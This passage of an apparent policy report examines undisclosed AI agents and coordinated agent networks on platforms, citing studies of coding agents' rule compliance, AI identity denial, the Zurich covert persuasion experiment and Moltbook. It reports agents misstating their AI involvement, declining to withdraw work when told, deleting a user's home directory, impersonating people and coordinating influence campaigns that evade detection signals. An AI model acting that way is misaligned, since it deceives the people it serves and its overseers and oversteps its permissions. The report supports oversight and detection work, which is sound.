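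Few policies explicitly ban unsupervised agents. Hora and colleagues recorded 188 measures against low-quality AI contributions, of which 26 (13.8%) ban autonomous agents, so at most 26 of the 281 policies (about 9%) contain such a ban. But an unsupervised agent would also break most of the 189 policies that require a high level of human involvement, typically a person who has reviewed and understood the work. Maintainers have no reliable way to detect when someone breaks these rules.

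### Complaints about AI on Reddit

Maintainers write policies about problems they expect or have already encountered. Complaints from ordinary users could show whether the four kinds of conduct trouble anyone else. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) lists AI harms drawn from Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026.

Researchers collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 forums with a high share of complaints about AI. A Google language model picked out 575,000 that seemed to describe harm from AI, then summarised each one and extracted short concepts such as "API token leaks". The model merged these concepts, arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, and assigned each post to one or more of them. In a check of 100 posts, the model's initial filter caught nearly all the relevant ones, but about three in ten of the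 posts it kept were irrelevant.

The category for autonomous agents contains 50,670 posts, or about 9% of the total. This figure is easy to misread because 23,241 of the posts are about smart devices and robots and another 6,011 are about self-driving vehicles. The subcategory for runaway agents has 8,933 posts, about 1.6% of the total. Most of these come from people whose own agent did something they hadn't approved. One person found that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. Such complaints belong with the agent's developer because there is no platform account to review.

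The taxonomy has no category that corresponds to any of the four candidates. The table lists the closest ones.

| Conduct | Closest subcategory | Posts | Why it is a poor match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed autonomy | Unlabelled AI content and slop | 12,623 | It concerns content, whoever posted it |
| Retaliation | Deepfakes and synthetic media abuse | 14,929 | It mostly concerns people who use AI tools against others |
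| Ban evasion | Wrongful account bans | 19,690 | The posters object to losing their own accounts |
| Coordinated agent activity | Political disinformation | 2,087 | It includes bot networks but also other fake news |

The four kinds of conduct may still occur. Rowe and colleagues left out posts that complained about "bots" without mentioning AI, but people who suspect an undeclared agent often use that word. They also left out all comments and any post under 50 words, which would exclude a short question such as "is this account a bot?" People who never suspect an agent won't post about it. And because the model built its categories from the most common concepts, a rare but serious problem such as retaliation could appear in the posts without getting its own category.

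The study is more informative about what people notice. They complain about the text and images in front of them and about agents they run themselves. Far more posts concern wrongful bans than runaway agents. But many of the forums studied are ones where people discuss problems with AI products, so the difference may not reflect how the two compare across Reddit.

### AI text, bulk contributions and unsupervised agents

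The subcategory "Unlabelled AI content and slop" combines the complaint that a contribution contains AI-written text with the complaint that there is too much poor material to review. Public debate often adds a third complaint, that no person is supervising the account. Any one of these problems can occur without the other two.

A developer who asks a chatbot to write one function, then tests and submits it, has contributed AI-written code. Most of the surveyed policies allow this, and many require no more than a note in the pull request.

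Bulk low-quality contributions are a problem because AI reduces the effort of producing work but not the effort of reviewing it. Yang and colleagues describe a 19,000-line pull request to Node.js, software for running JavaScript outside a browser, which led more than 80 developers to petition for a ban on AI-assisted contributions. A member of the project's steering committee had submitted it and did not hide having used Claude Code. Whatever its quality, the request was a burden because of its size, so a report about undisclosed agents would not have addressed the problem.

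Projects already have ways to deal with volume and poor quality. In the survey by Hora and colleagues, 91 of the 188 measures involve closing pull requests with little or no review, and 39 involve banning or blocking users. Kilo Code generally limits contributors to three open pull requests at a time, and PocketBase has temporarily stopped accepting them from outsiders. The Requests project permanently bans accounts for automated mass pull requests "whether they belong to a human or not", so maintainers don't have to prove who or what is behind an account. These measures may hurt newcomers, though Hora and colleagues note that nobody has yet established how they affect legitimate contributors.

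An unsupervised agent can avoid complaints about both quality and volume. Suppose it submits one sound fix a week under a human name and politely answers every question from reviewers. The maintainers would still think they are training a newcomer who may stay with the project, and they would look for a person to take responsibility if a fix later caused damage.

A report option for undisclosed autonomy should cover only cases like this one. A post that merely sounds like a chatbot wrote it belongs under the platform's rules on AI content, if it has any. Forty poor pull requests in a day belong under spam or the project's quality rules. If an account does both, the reporter can choose the spam option and add the "agent suspected" marker. An agent that declares itself in a project that bans agents has broken the project's rule but hasn't hidden that it is an agent.

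The wording of the report option matters because people will report what they can see. An option labeled "This is AI" would attract complaints about how posts are written. "This account seems to run without a person and doesn't say so" is longer but describes what users should report. The form could then let them list signs of unsupervised activity, such as replies at all hours for several days.

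The maintainers of the testing tool Vitest have a procedure that a platform could adapt. They label a pull request or issue "maybe automated" if it seems to come from AI with no human involvement, and close it after three days unless a person responds. A wrongly suspected contributor can keep the submission open by replying, and maintainers don't have to prove that an agent was at work. However, an agent can also reply within three days and claim to be a person.

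## Experiments on whether agents disclose themselves and whether people can tell

An agent's work may be unlabeled because its operator wanted to hide the agent's involvement, or because the agent was never told that it had to identify itself. Experiments can distinguish between these explanations because the researchers know what instructions the agent had. They can also show whether people notice undeclared agents and how people treat declared ones.

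### A test of AI contribution rules

In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) collected 455 rules from 102 open-source communities and tested whether coding agents follow them. The rules either ban AI contributions, require disclosure, require the contributor to run certain checks, or reserve a step for a human.

The researchers scanned about 16,200 recently closed issues and kept simple bugs in projects whose rule was already in force at the time. The benchmark has 106 issues from 49 projects. For each issue, they rebuilt the project as it stood before the fix and left out all later history so that an agent couldn't copy the real solution. The agent then had to write the code and a pull request description.

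Each of four models first worked without help. In other runs, a file that the agent loads automatically included either a one-sentence reminder that the project had an AI policy or the text of the rule itself. If an unaided run broke the rule, the researchers sent the agent one message naming the clause and asking for a correction.

Software checked plain facts, such as whether a test had run. A language model judged the rest and had to cite evidence from the run. An uncertain answer counted as a failure. A disclosure passed only if it named the right AI company, and a refusal passed only if the agent said it was declining because of the project's rule.

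Without help, the agents opened the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 runs (3.5%). The table shows how often they disclosed AI use where a project required it. Most figures are based on 29 or 30 runs.

| Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
| Reminder | 14% | 31% | 60% | 37% |
| Rule quoted | 20% | 60% | 76% | 77% |
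| No help, then one correction | 81% | 55% | 96% | 97% |

Yang and colleagues summarise these results as a rise to between 77% and 97% after a reminder, a quotation or feedback. That range fits Claude Sonnet 4.6 and very nearly fits GPT-5.5, but only when the models were shown the rule or given corrective feedback. No model exceeded 60% with the reminder alone, and quoting the rule had no effect on DeepSeek.

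Some disclosures were false. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as Claude's, and some agents ticked a box stating that no AI had been involved. A maintainer who found out would probably suspect the operator of lying, although nobody had told the agents to hide anything.

Agents followed bans far less often than disclosure rules. None declined to contribute unless the ban was quoted to them, and then only GPT-5.5 did, in 3 of 30 runs. When a message told the agents to withdraw their finished work, GPT-5.5 didn't do so in any of 30 runs, and even Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 7 of 30. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents readily add a step to their work but resist undoing it. A project that bans AI therefore needs a control outside the agent, such as a check that blocks the merge.

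### What to do about a first offence

Across all four kinds of rule, the agent never opened the policy in 242 of the 248 unaided violations. DeepSeek's results suggest that ignorance didn't cause all of them, but for the other three models, quoting the rule removed between half and two-thirds of the disclosure failures. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a benchmark of 500 tasks that covers project policies such as those on code style and documentation, found a smaller gain of 8.75% in average compliance when agents had the policies in advance.

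A platform that suspends an account for its first missing disclosure would therefore often punish an operator for breaking a rule that the agent never read. It would be better to first send a notice that quotes the rule and sets a deadline for adding the disclosure. One such message corrected 18 of 19 failed runs for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 11 of 25 for GPT-5.3-Codex. An account that ignores the notice or answers it falsely has much less excuse.

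The notice should also go to the operator. The experiment ended with the corrected submission, and an agent might well repeat the mistake in its next session unless someone changes its instructions. Even a correct disclosure usually shows only that AI helped, not whether anyone is supervising the account.

### Asking the account

A forum member could ask another account whether it is an AI. *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark by UK government researchers, measured what happens when people do. The researchers gave 784 people a conversation and asked what they would write next to find out whether the other party was an AI. Only 31% of the replies asked directly. Others asked about the other party's life, proposed a video call or tried to trick it into obeying a silly command. People were less direct in dating scenarios, where the question might offend a human match.

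The researchers then asked 17 text models the direct questions, with each model playing a role such as a bank's customer service agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 admitted to being an AI in 92% of cases and GPT-4o in 13%, and the lowest rate was 8%. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model. In a separate test of the best performers, including speech models, adding a single instruction never to admit being an AI cut disclosure to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed in nearly 90% of cases when it had no role or instruction, but in less than 5% when given the instruction.

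An operator may not even need that instruction. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) found that models described themselves as AI in over 99% of answers when they had no assigned profession, but in only 36.2% when they played a professional such as a neurosurgeon. The questions were about the source of the models' expertise, so many of the models omitted that they were AI rather than denying it. The coffee retailer could get a similar effect by telling the agent that it is an experienced barista.

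An admission is therefore good evidence that an account is an agent, but a denial is very weak evidence that it isn't. The operator can control the agent's answer with one sentence of instructions, so a platform with doubts should ask whoever registered the account.

### The experiment on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies in these debates.

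The abstract *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes an experiment in which software picked new posts and randomly assigned each to one of three conditions. In the first, the models saw only the post. In the second, another model also guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 earlier contributions. In the third, a model trained on delta-winning comments imitated the forum's style. The system wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, a model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and the account posted it, usually after about 15 minutes. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

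| Replies | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Post only | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Forum style | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human comments | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The AI's advantage over people is large, but the comparison favours the AI. The human figure includes every casual direct reply to a post, while each AI reply was the best of 16 candidates. The researchers also commented on 1,061 posts but excluded those the posters later deleted, which left 478. If unpersuaded people were more likely to delete their posts, the rates are too high. A delta also records what someone thought at the time, and the researchers did not follow up to see whether the change lasted. Personalisation, the most intrusive part of the design, added only one percentage point.

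False testimony may have made the comments more persuasive. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9% claimed a personal identity or experience. The accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. An AI label would have shown readers at once that such claims were false. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that disclosure rules alone are not enough, because the comments also appealed to outside authority and used other persuasive techniques that a label doesn't address.

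According to the researchers, no user ever voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments. The forum's rules may partly explain this. When the moderators revealed the experiment, they had to explain that Rule 3 didn't stop people from discussing the fake accounts, so some members may have kept earlier doubts to themselves.

Reddit's systems were better than its users at detecting the accounts. The researchers started with 34, and Reddit hid the posts of 21 of them within two weeks, as Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. It isn't clear how Reddit identified them. The other 13 ran for months. A search for unusual volume would have found nothing, because the experiment's roughly 1,700 comments over four months averaged about 14 a day on a forum that gets 7,000 a day.

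### The breach and its consequences

The experiment also broke the forum's rules, which prohibit undisclosed AI content and bots. The researchers admitted this when they wrote to the moderators in March 2025, after the study had ended, and argued that the study's importance justified breaking the rules. The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), which called the forum "a decidedly human space" and said they would have refused permission. They also objected that the researchers had switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without going back to the ethics commission.

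The moderators filed a complaint with the university. They wanted an apology, a review of the study's approval, and no publication of the results. The ethics commission had already formally warned the lead researcher, but it considered the risks minimal and thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate. After the public reaction, the researchers decided not to publish and, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, permanently stopped using the data.

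Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the experiment violated Reddit's user agreement and rules as well as the forum's rules, and announced "formal legal demands", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Reddit removed the accounts. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), a moderator said the accounts had broken the site's rule against misleading impersonation. That argument works for an account that claims to be a rape survivor, but much less well for the coffee account.

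The moderators learned which accounts to act on only because the researchers gave them a list, which a marketing company would not have done. Because a researcher approved each comment, the accounts were not agents in the strict sense, and a rule limited to accounts with no human approval would have let the team argue that it was exempt. The forum's rule applied to the accounts because it covered undisclosed AI content as well as bots.

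### Can people tell?

In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 786 people worked on short tasks in text chats of three. Some of their teammates were AI agents, which nobody told them until afterwards. When asked, participants correctly identified 31.7% of the AI teammates and wrongly identified 27.6% of the human ones as AI. Their ability to tell AI from human teammates, measured by d′, was 0.117, where zero means pure guessing, and the confidence interval included zero. Knowing more about AI made no reliable difference.

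Participants were suspicious of teammates who replied fast, wrote fluently or seemed scripted, but these signs were poor indicators of whether a teammate was an AI. Slower replies were associated with AI across the whole experiment, once the researchers accounted for other features of the conversation. A forum member who suspects the coffee account because it answers within two minutes may be right, but the speed of its answers is poor evidence.

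If 50 of a forum's 1,000 accounts were agents and members judged every account as accurately as these participants did, they would identify 16 agents and wrongly accuse 262 people. About one accusation in 17 would be correct. Real reporters can stay silent when they are unsure, which should raise that proportion, but one member's impression is still not enough to justify a sanction.

A statistical model that used features of the conversations, such as word choice and tone, picked out the AI teammate in 95.3% of the groups with two people and one agent. But Yan and colleagues trained and tested the model on agents they had designed themselves. A platform would face agents of many designs, some built to avoid detection.

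Other experiments are a little more encouraging. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people who compared real Reddit discussions with AI-written ones picked out the real one in 61% of cases. In *A Turing Test for "Localness"* (2025), people recognised AI partners fairly well when the conversation was about local places. Shared knowledge of a specialised subject might help in the same way. For example, regulars on a coffee forum may notice an account that has never mentioned cleaning a grinder.

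### What a label changes

The strongest evidence that disclosure reduces trust comes from 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann with more than 3,000 participants. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises their finding that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, because they considered it less legitimate. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) adds that trust fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so a platform can't prevent this loss of trust just by making everyone disclose.

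Labels often have little effect on outcomes other than trust. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 94.6% of people who saw an AI label on a policy argument believed it. Their support for the policy moved about as much as that of people who saw no label (a difference of 0.11 points, confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), based on a representative UK sample, found that a label made text seem less accurate and the policy it described less interesting, but had no significant effect on support.

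*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a bot that suggested arguments missing from a discussion, and participants expressed about as many different arguments whether or not the bot was labeled as AI. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that a plain notice that a chatbot was AI changed measures of how people saw it by at most 0.08 standard deviations.

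These results suggest that honest operators lose little by labelling their agents, and that a label does little to protect readers from manipulation. If the coffee account disclosed that it was an AI agent, its advice might sell almost as many of the favoured brand's grinders. The disclosure would still tell members what they were dealing with and, if it named the retailer, who profits.

One fear about disclosing AI use is that reviewers will mark down good code. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) had each participant review four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels for the author's job title and use of AI. The job title biased the ratings, but the AI label didn't. The participants worked where AI was already common, so volunteers on a project who resent AI could react differently. The label also described a developer who used AI, not an agent working alone.

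Records of actual reviews are harder to interpret. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated and human pull requests in the same GitHub projects. Most of the AI-generated ones received no review, and people gave more direct feedback on the human ones. People often took part in the AI-generated ones by steering the agent, which suggests that many of these agents were working for someone on the project who saw no need for a formal review. The lack of review could also reflect neglect of good contributions.

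### Do labels punish the honest?

If disclosure costs trust and few people can spot an agent that doesn't disclose itself, a labelling rule may mostly hurt operators who follow it and may even help those who don't. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews earlier work in which warnings on some items made the unlabelled ones more credible, even after the researchers had explained how the labelling worked. Similarly, an undeclared agent could look more human on a forum where agents that disclose themselves are labelled.

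Automatic filters may also block comments from agents that disclose they are AI. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes a fact-checking agent that identified itself as AI on YouTube, where many of its early comments disappeared. Its developers suspected that either the links in the comments or the disclosure was the cause. More comments got through once the agent dropped the links and posted less often, so the disclosure was probably not the main problem.

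The objection is partly right, but a platform can offset the disadvantage of a label by giving declared agents something in return, such as a higher posting limit or protection from suspension for a first mistake. Hora and Robbes report that the infrastructure project Terraform asks agents to identify themselves in the title of a pull request "for expedited processing". A clearer promise would work better, because expedited processing doesn't guarantee acceptance, and an operator might reasonably wonder whether it means a quick rejection.

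The penalty for hiding also matters. Suppose an operator would lose 10 of every 100 accepted fixes by labeling its agent, but all 100 if the agent were exposed as undeclared. Hiding would then benefit the operator only if the chance of exposure were below 10%, so the platform would have to catch at least 10% of the operators who hid. That is hard for a platform that relies on users' suspicions, but easier for one that checks account records. The penalty for declaring an agent also has to stay small, because if labeled agents lost 50 fixes instead of 10, the platform would have to catch half of the operators who hid.

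Undeclared agents don't always escape notice, either. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers closed some contributions only because they looked AI-generated, and closed most without comment. This hurts undeclared agents, but also people whose work only looks AI-generated. A trusted way to declare an agent might reduce this guesswork.

Part of the penalty is also fair. The matplotlib maintainer who prepared a task for a newcomer had no reason to spend that effort on an agent, however good its code was. A label that leads him to mentor an agent less works as intended. The penalty would be unfair if the same code were judged technically worse because of the label, but the review experiment found no sign of that.

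### From the laboratory to a live forum

Forum members might be better or worse at recognizing AI than these results suggest. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, participants met each teammate once, in a short chat, without a warning that AI might be present. Forum members can read months of posts and may already be wary. But the researchers asked every participant to judge each teammate's identity, while most forum members never consider the question.

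Label experiments usually show people one text and immediately ask for an opinion. Their results on trust may carry over fairly well to platforms, because earlier studies found that the trust penalty appears mainly where people believe that AI and human content are mixed, as on most platforms. Their results on behaviour are less certain to carry over, because a regular on the coffee forum might trust one labelled answer but ignore the account after the twentieth.

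The compliance benchmark used real projects and rules but only simple bugs, and no maintainer replied. Newer models may disclose more often. Better models won't necessarily respect bans, since GPT-5.5 disclosed most reliably without help but was the least likely to withdraw.

One experiment took place on live Reddit. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave awards to inexperienced users from an account that looked like a person's or one that introduced itself with "I'm a bot, beep boop". They observed 2,442 contributions, including those of a control group that received no awards. Recipients were significantly more likely to message the apparent person back. Otherwise the source made little difference, except that people posted less after a bot told them they had won a lottery. That effect is uncertain because the researchers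 ran many comparisons and didn't correct for them. The results also may not apply to conversations with an agent, since the experiment used one-line awards.

Oda and colleagues conclude that platforms need clear labels for automated accounts. They too worked without the recipients' consent and used what they call mild deception. After six months, Reddit hid two of their accounts that appeared to be human. The most realistic tests of undisclosed accounts tend to break the rules they are meant to inform, so platforms will probably have to rely on both laboratory results and their own records.

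### Undisclosed autonomy and the four questions

Existing rules on many platforms don't cover agents that operate without disclosing that they are autonomous. GitHub's account terms don't require machine accounts to be labeled, and impersonation rules apply only to accounts that invent a personal history. Wikipedia and r/changemyview do prohibit undeclared bots.

Reporters can rarely recognise an agent from its conversation, and whether an agent denies being one depends on its instructions. The reviewer has to look instead at activity over several weeks, registration data and the operator's answer to a direct question.

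The operator must be the respondent. An agent can add a missing label when it receives a notice, but only the operator can make the label permanent or say truthfully who is responsible. The usual sanction also fails here, as it would with the coffee account. A label corrects the problem and keeps the good answers.

Platforms that have no rule against undisclosed autonomy therefore need to write one, then add a separate report category for it. The rule should cover accounts on which software holds conversations under an invented identity, even if a person approves each post, as in the Zurich case. On platforms that already have a rule, an "agent suspected" marker on the nearest report category is enough.

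A report in this category should start an inquiry and never lead directly to a penalty. If the account's records support the suspicion, the platform sends the notice to the account and its registered contact. The operator can then add a label, show that a person writes the posts, or close the account. The platform should suspend the account only if nobody answers or the answer proves false. In the coffee example, the retailer would have to add a line to the profile saying that an AI agent runs the account and for which shop.

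## Studies of coordinated activity among agents

An undeclared agent misleads people about who is behind one account. Several agents acting together can also mislead them about how many people share an opinion, even if no single post breaks a rule. Platforms have investigated networks of coordinated accounts for years as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, but they developed their methods to detect accounts run by people and simple scripts.

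### What investigators look for

Investigators look for accounts that resemble each other too closely to be independent. They mainly use four signals:

- shared infrastructure, such as logins from the same device or IP address
- timing, such as accounts that repeatedly post within seconds of each other
- repeated text, hashtags or links
- hidden common control, which investigators usually infer from the other signals and from registration or payment records

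Repeated text is least useful as a sign of coordination when each agent writes its own posts. If the coffee retailer ran 12 accounts, one could praise a grinder's motor, another could complain about the noise of a rival's grinder, and a third could ask a question for the others to answer. A search for copied sentences would find nothing. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn about groups of agents that imitate human social behaviour and can vary their posting rhythms, which makes timing a weaker signal. Shared infrastructure is harder to hide, although residential proxies help.

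Agents also cause false alarms. Unrelated operators often use the same few models and rent servers from the same companies, and popular agent software runs its agents on similar schedules. Similarities that would be suspicious between two people may only show that two agents have the same default settings.

Timing can still reveal coordination when the text of comments does not. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, identified four accounts that had posted 131,399 comments on Moltbook, the social network for agents. These made up nearly a third of the comments in the main sample. The four accounts' comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, but on the 877 posts where at least two of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Such short gaps are hard to explain by chance, even for independent scripts watching the same feed, because these accounts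 took about 12 minutes on average to respond to a new post. Li concludes that one person controlled all four, but concedes that the varied text could point to several operators.

### Harmful posts and who wrote them

10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) covers 228,684 Moltbook posts by about 39,500 accounts between 28 January and 13 February 2026. A language model sorted the posts by type of harm. Reviewers checked a sample of about 400, and a security expert reviewed the posts the model had marked as malicious.

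| Category | Typical content | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Ordinary discussion | 186,891 | 81.72% |
| Toxic | Harassment, insults, hate speech | 8,453 | 3.70% |
| Manipulative | False authority, urgency, appeals to fear | 29,449 | 12.88% |
| Malicious | Scams, theft of login details, harmful commands | 3,378 | 1.48% |
| Harmful, type not assigned | | 513 | 0.22% |

10a Labs found that 18.28% of posts were harmful. Manipulative posts made up 70% of these, and reviewers disagreed with the model most often on this category. 10a Labs acknowledges that the model may have overcounted manipulative posts. Without them, the harmful share would be 5.4%.

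On 31 January, two accounts with similar names posted 7,179 times in two campaigns, including 4,999 posts in one minute. 10a Labs believes one operator probably ran both. If the model marked all of these posts as harmful, they account for about 17% of the harmful total. The share of harmful posts is therefore a poor measure of how many agents misbehave. These campaigns were also much cruder than the one Li describes. They repeated the same text thousands of times, so an ordinary spam filter could have caught them.

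### Votes, norms and limits

Reddit users can downvote bad posts, and a forum's regulars can make clear that certain conduct is unwelcome. Moltbook copied the voting system, but its agents hardly used it to express disapproval. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments collected over 40 days. The posts received about 3.2 million upvotes and only 19,340 downvotes, and the comments received 1,084 downvotes in total.

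The ten accounts with the most toxic, manipulative or malicious contributions produced about a fifth of all such content in the part of the data that the researchers classified. Other agents gave these accounts 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Voting therefore did little to restrain agents, and the researchers found no evidence that agents enforced community norms in other ways.

Platform limits had more effect. After Moltbook capped what new agents could do on their first day, their average number of actions that day fell from 33 to 4. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents change their behaviour in response to hard limits but not soft guidance.

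The evidence for that distinction is mixed. Two of the changes counted as effective limits were sentences in the instruction files that agents read. One told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in the main forum, and daily posts about it there fell by 83%. Another told them not to post just because some time had passed, and total posts fell by 48%. Agents evidently follow some written guidance, particularly when it clearly prohibits something or is part of their regular checklist. The comparisons also have no control group, and Moltbook was changing quickly. The cap on new agents is still the most useful result for other platforms, because moderators can impose a cap without proving that accounts are coordinating.

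### How much people directed the agents

Li also tried to estimate how many Moltbook accounts acted on their own. OpenClaw, the software behind most of them, wakes an agent at regular intervals, so Li treated regular posting as a sign of autonomy and irregular posting as a sign that a person was intervening. Li measured regularity by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Li classed 15.3% of accounts as autonomous (a coefficient below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (above 1.0), and left the rest unclassified.

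These figures are shares of accounts, not posts. They cover only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, or 18% of the total. Shambaugh treated the estimate as a share of all activity on Moltbook, which Li did not measure.

Irregular timing is also weak evidence that a person is operating an account. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active accounts still running at the end of their study, and interpreted it as a sign of automation. One of those accounts had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions, faster than any person could act.

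Moltbook also changed its schedule during Li's two-week study, telling agents on 5 February to check in every 30 minutes instead of every four hours, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for five days and then exactly every 30 minutes for five days would have a coefficient of variation of about 1.24. Li would class it as human-influenced even if no human had intervened.

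Li's best supporting evidence comes from a security shutdown, after which people had to log their agents in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, which fits the idea that people were watching those accounts more closely. But Li had no accounts known to be human-directed to test the method on, so the true share of human-directed accounts remains uncertain.

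This uncertainty barely affects the use of harmful-post counts to measure what agents were exposed to, because a scam is equally dangerous whoever wrote it, but it matters much more for claims about what agents do on their own. Li traced six topics that drew press attention, including a crustacean-themed religion and manifestos against humanity, and found none that began with a clearly autonomous account. The spam campaigns also seem to come from people running several accounts. Moltbook is therefore good evidence that people can coordinate through agents, but weak evidence that agents organise themselves.

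Studies disagree on how many people operate the agents. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found about 17,000 human accounts behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 agents per account. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 linked X accounts, only eight of which had more than one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. However, the X data can't rule out common control, because one person can open many X accounts and 71% of the linked accounts had a default picture and no biography.

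### Agents that converge without a plan

Agents with different operators might also start acting together without anyone arranging it. In *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) looked for coordination among 11,874 Moltbook agents over 30 days. They counted an episode whenever a minimum number of agents commented or voted on the same item within a short time. About 98% of episodes lasted less than a day. Posts with episodes had roughly six times as many early interactions as similar posts without them, and over three times as much visibility.

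The difference in early interactions partly results from the definition, since a post needs several quick interactions to qualify. Agents that check the same feed on similar schedules can also produce an episode without planning it. Mukherjee and colleagues caution that coordination isn't necessarily malicious and that their labels are not confirmed cases.

For *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues built a private copy of Moltbook and exposed OpenClaw agents to false information there. The false information misled the agents in up to 61% of cases, and apparent agreement among other accounts influenced them most. On the real site, however, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents adapted little to feedback and did not become more alike by interacting. Planted agreement can evidently push agents in the same direction, but ordinary contact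 between them doesn't seem to.

### Simulated influence campaigns

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, tested how agents behave when they share a goal. Their simulated social network had ten agents that campaigned for a political candidate and 40 that represented ordinary users. The researchers never told the campaigners how to coordinate. In one version, they gave the campaigners only the goal and a campaign hashtag. In another, they also told them who their teammates were. In a third, the campaigners regularly discussed and agreed on a strategy.

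| | Goal only | Known teammates | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Similarity of campaigners' posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what campaigners re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Re-shares per campaign post by ordinary users | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

Without being told who their teammates were, campaigners directed 82% of their re-shares to teammates' posts, compared with about 18% if they had chosen accounts at random. The shared hashtag and message probably made allies easy to recognise. An operator who gives agents a list of their teammates gets much of the benefit of a planning meeting, without creating messages between agents that investigators could find.

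The results also suggest that text can still be useful as evidence. Posts by ordinary users in the simulation had a similarity of only 0.61 to 0.63, so the campaigners stood out even though each wrote its own posts. A detector that compares meaning might have caught them where a search for copied sentences would fail. But the comments from Li's four accounts were unusually varied, so an operator who wants variety can probably get it.

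Orlando and colleagues ran each version only three times, and no real people took part. All the campaigners had the same assignment, so the simulation shows how easily one operator's agents can cooperate, but not whether agents with unrelated tasks would form a campaign.

### What the swarms article forecasts

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious swarm as agents that keep their identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they say, adapt to responses in real time, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms. The article's evidence covers parts of this definition, but none of the following examples meets all of it. Language models have changed people's firmly held beliefs in laboratory settings. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network has copied articles across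 hundreds of sites, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data.

The most serious harms have only been predicted. Schroeder and colleagues expect that one operator could run thousands of personas, fake a consensus across political divides, drive journalists out of public life through harassment, or undermine trust in election authorities. They say these harms depend on how platforms and governments respond.

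The main historical example Schroeder and colleagues use is Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that AI removes the limits on cost and speed that held such campaigns back. This is plausible, but to reach more people, an operator would also need agents that could get into communities the older campaign never reached, and the article doesn't document a case of this.

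Schroeder and colleagues recommend that platforms continuously scan for unusual patterns of coordination and submit to public audits. They admit that genuine grassroots movements also come in bursts and that operators could train agents to imitate these movements. A high score from a detector should therefore prompt a review rather than an automatic ban.

### Teams in which no agent takes responsibility

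A group of agents can also cause harm without anyone intending it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers on the same tasks, all running on the same Anthropic model. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both.

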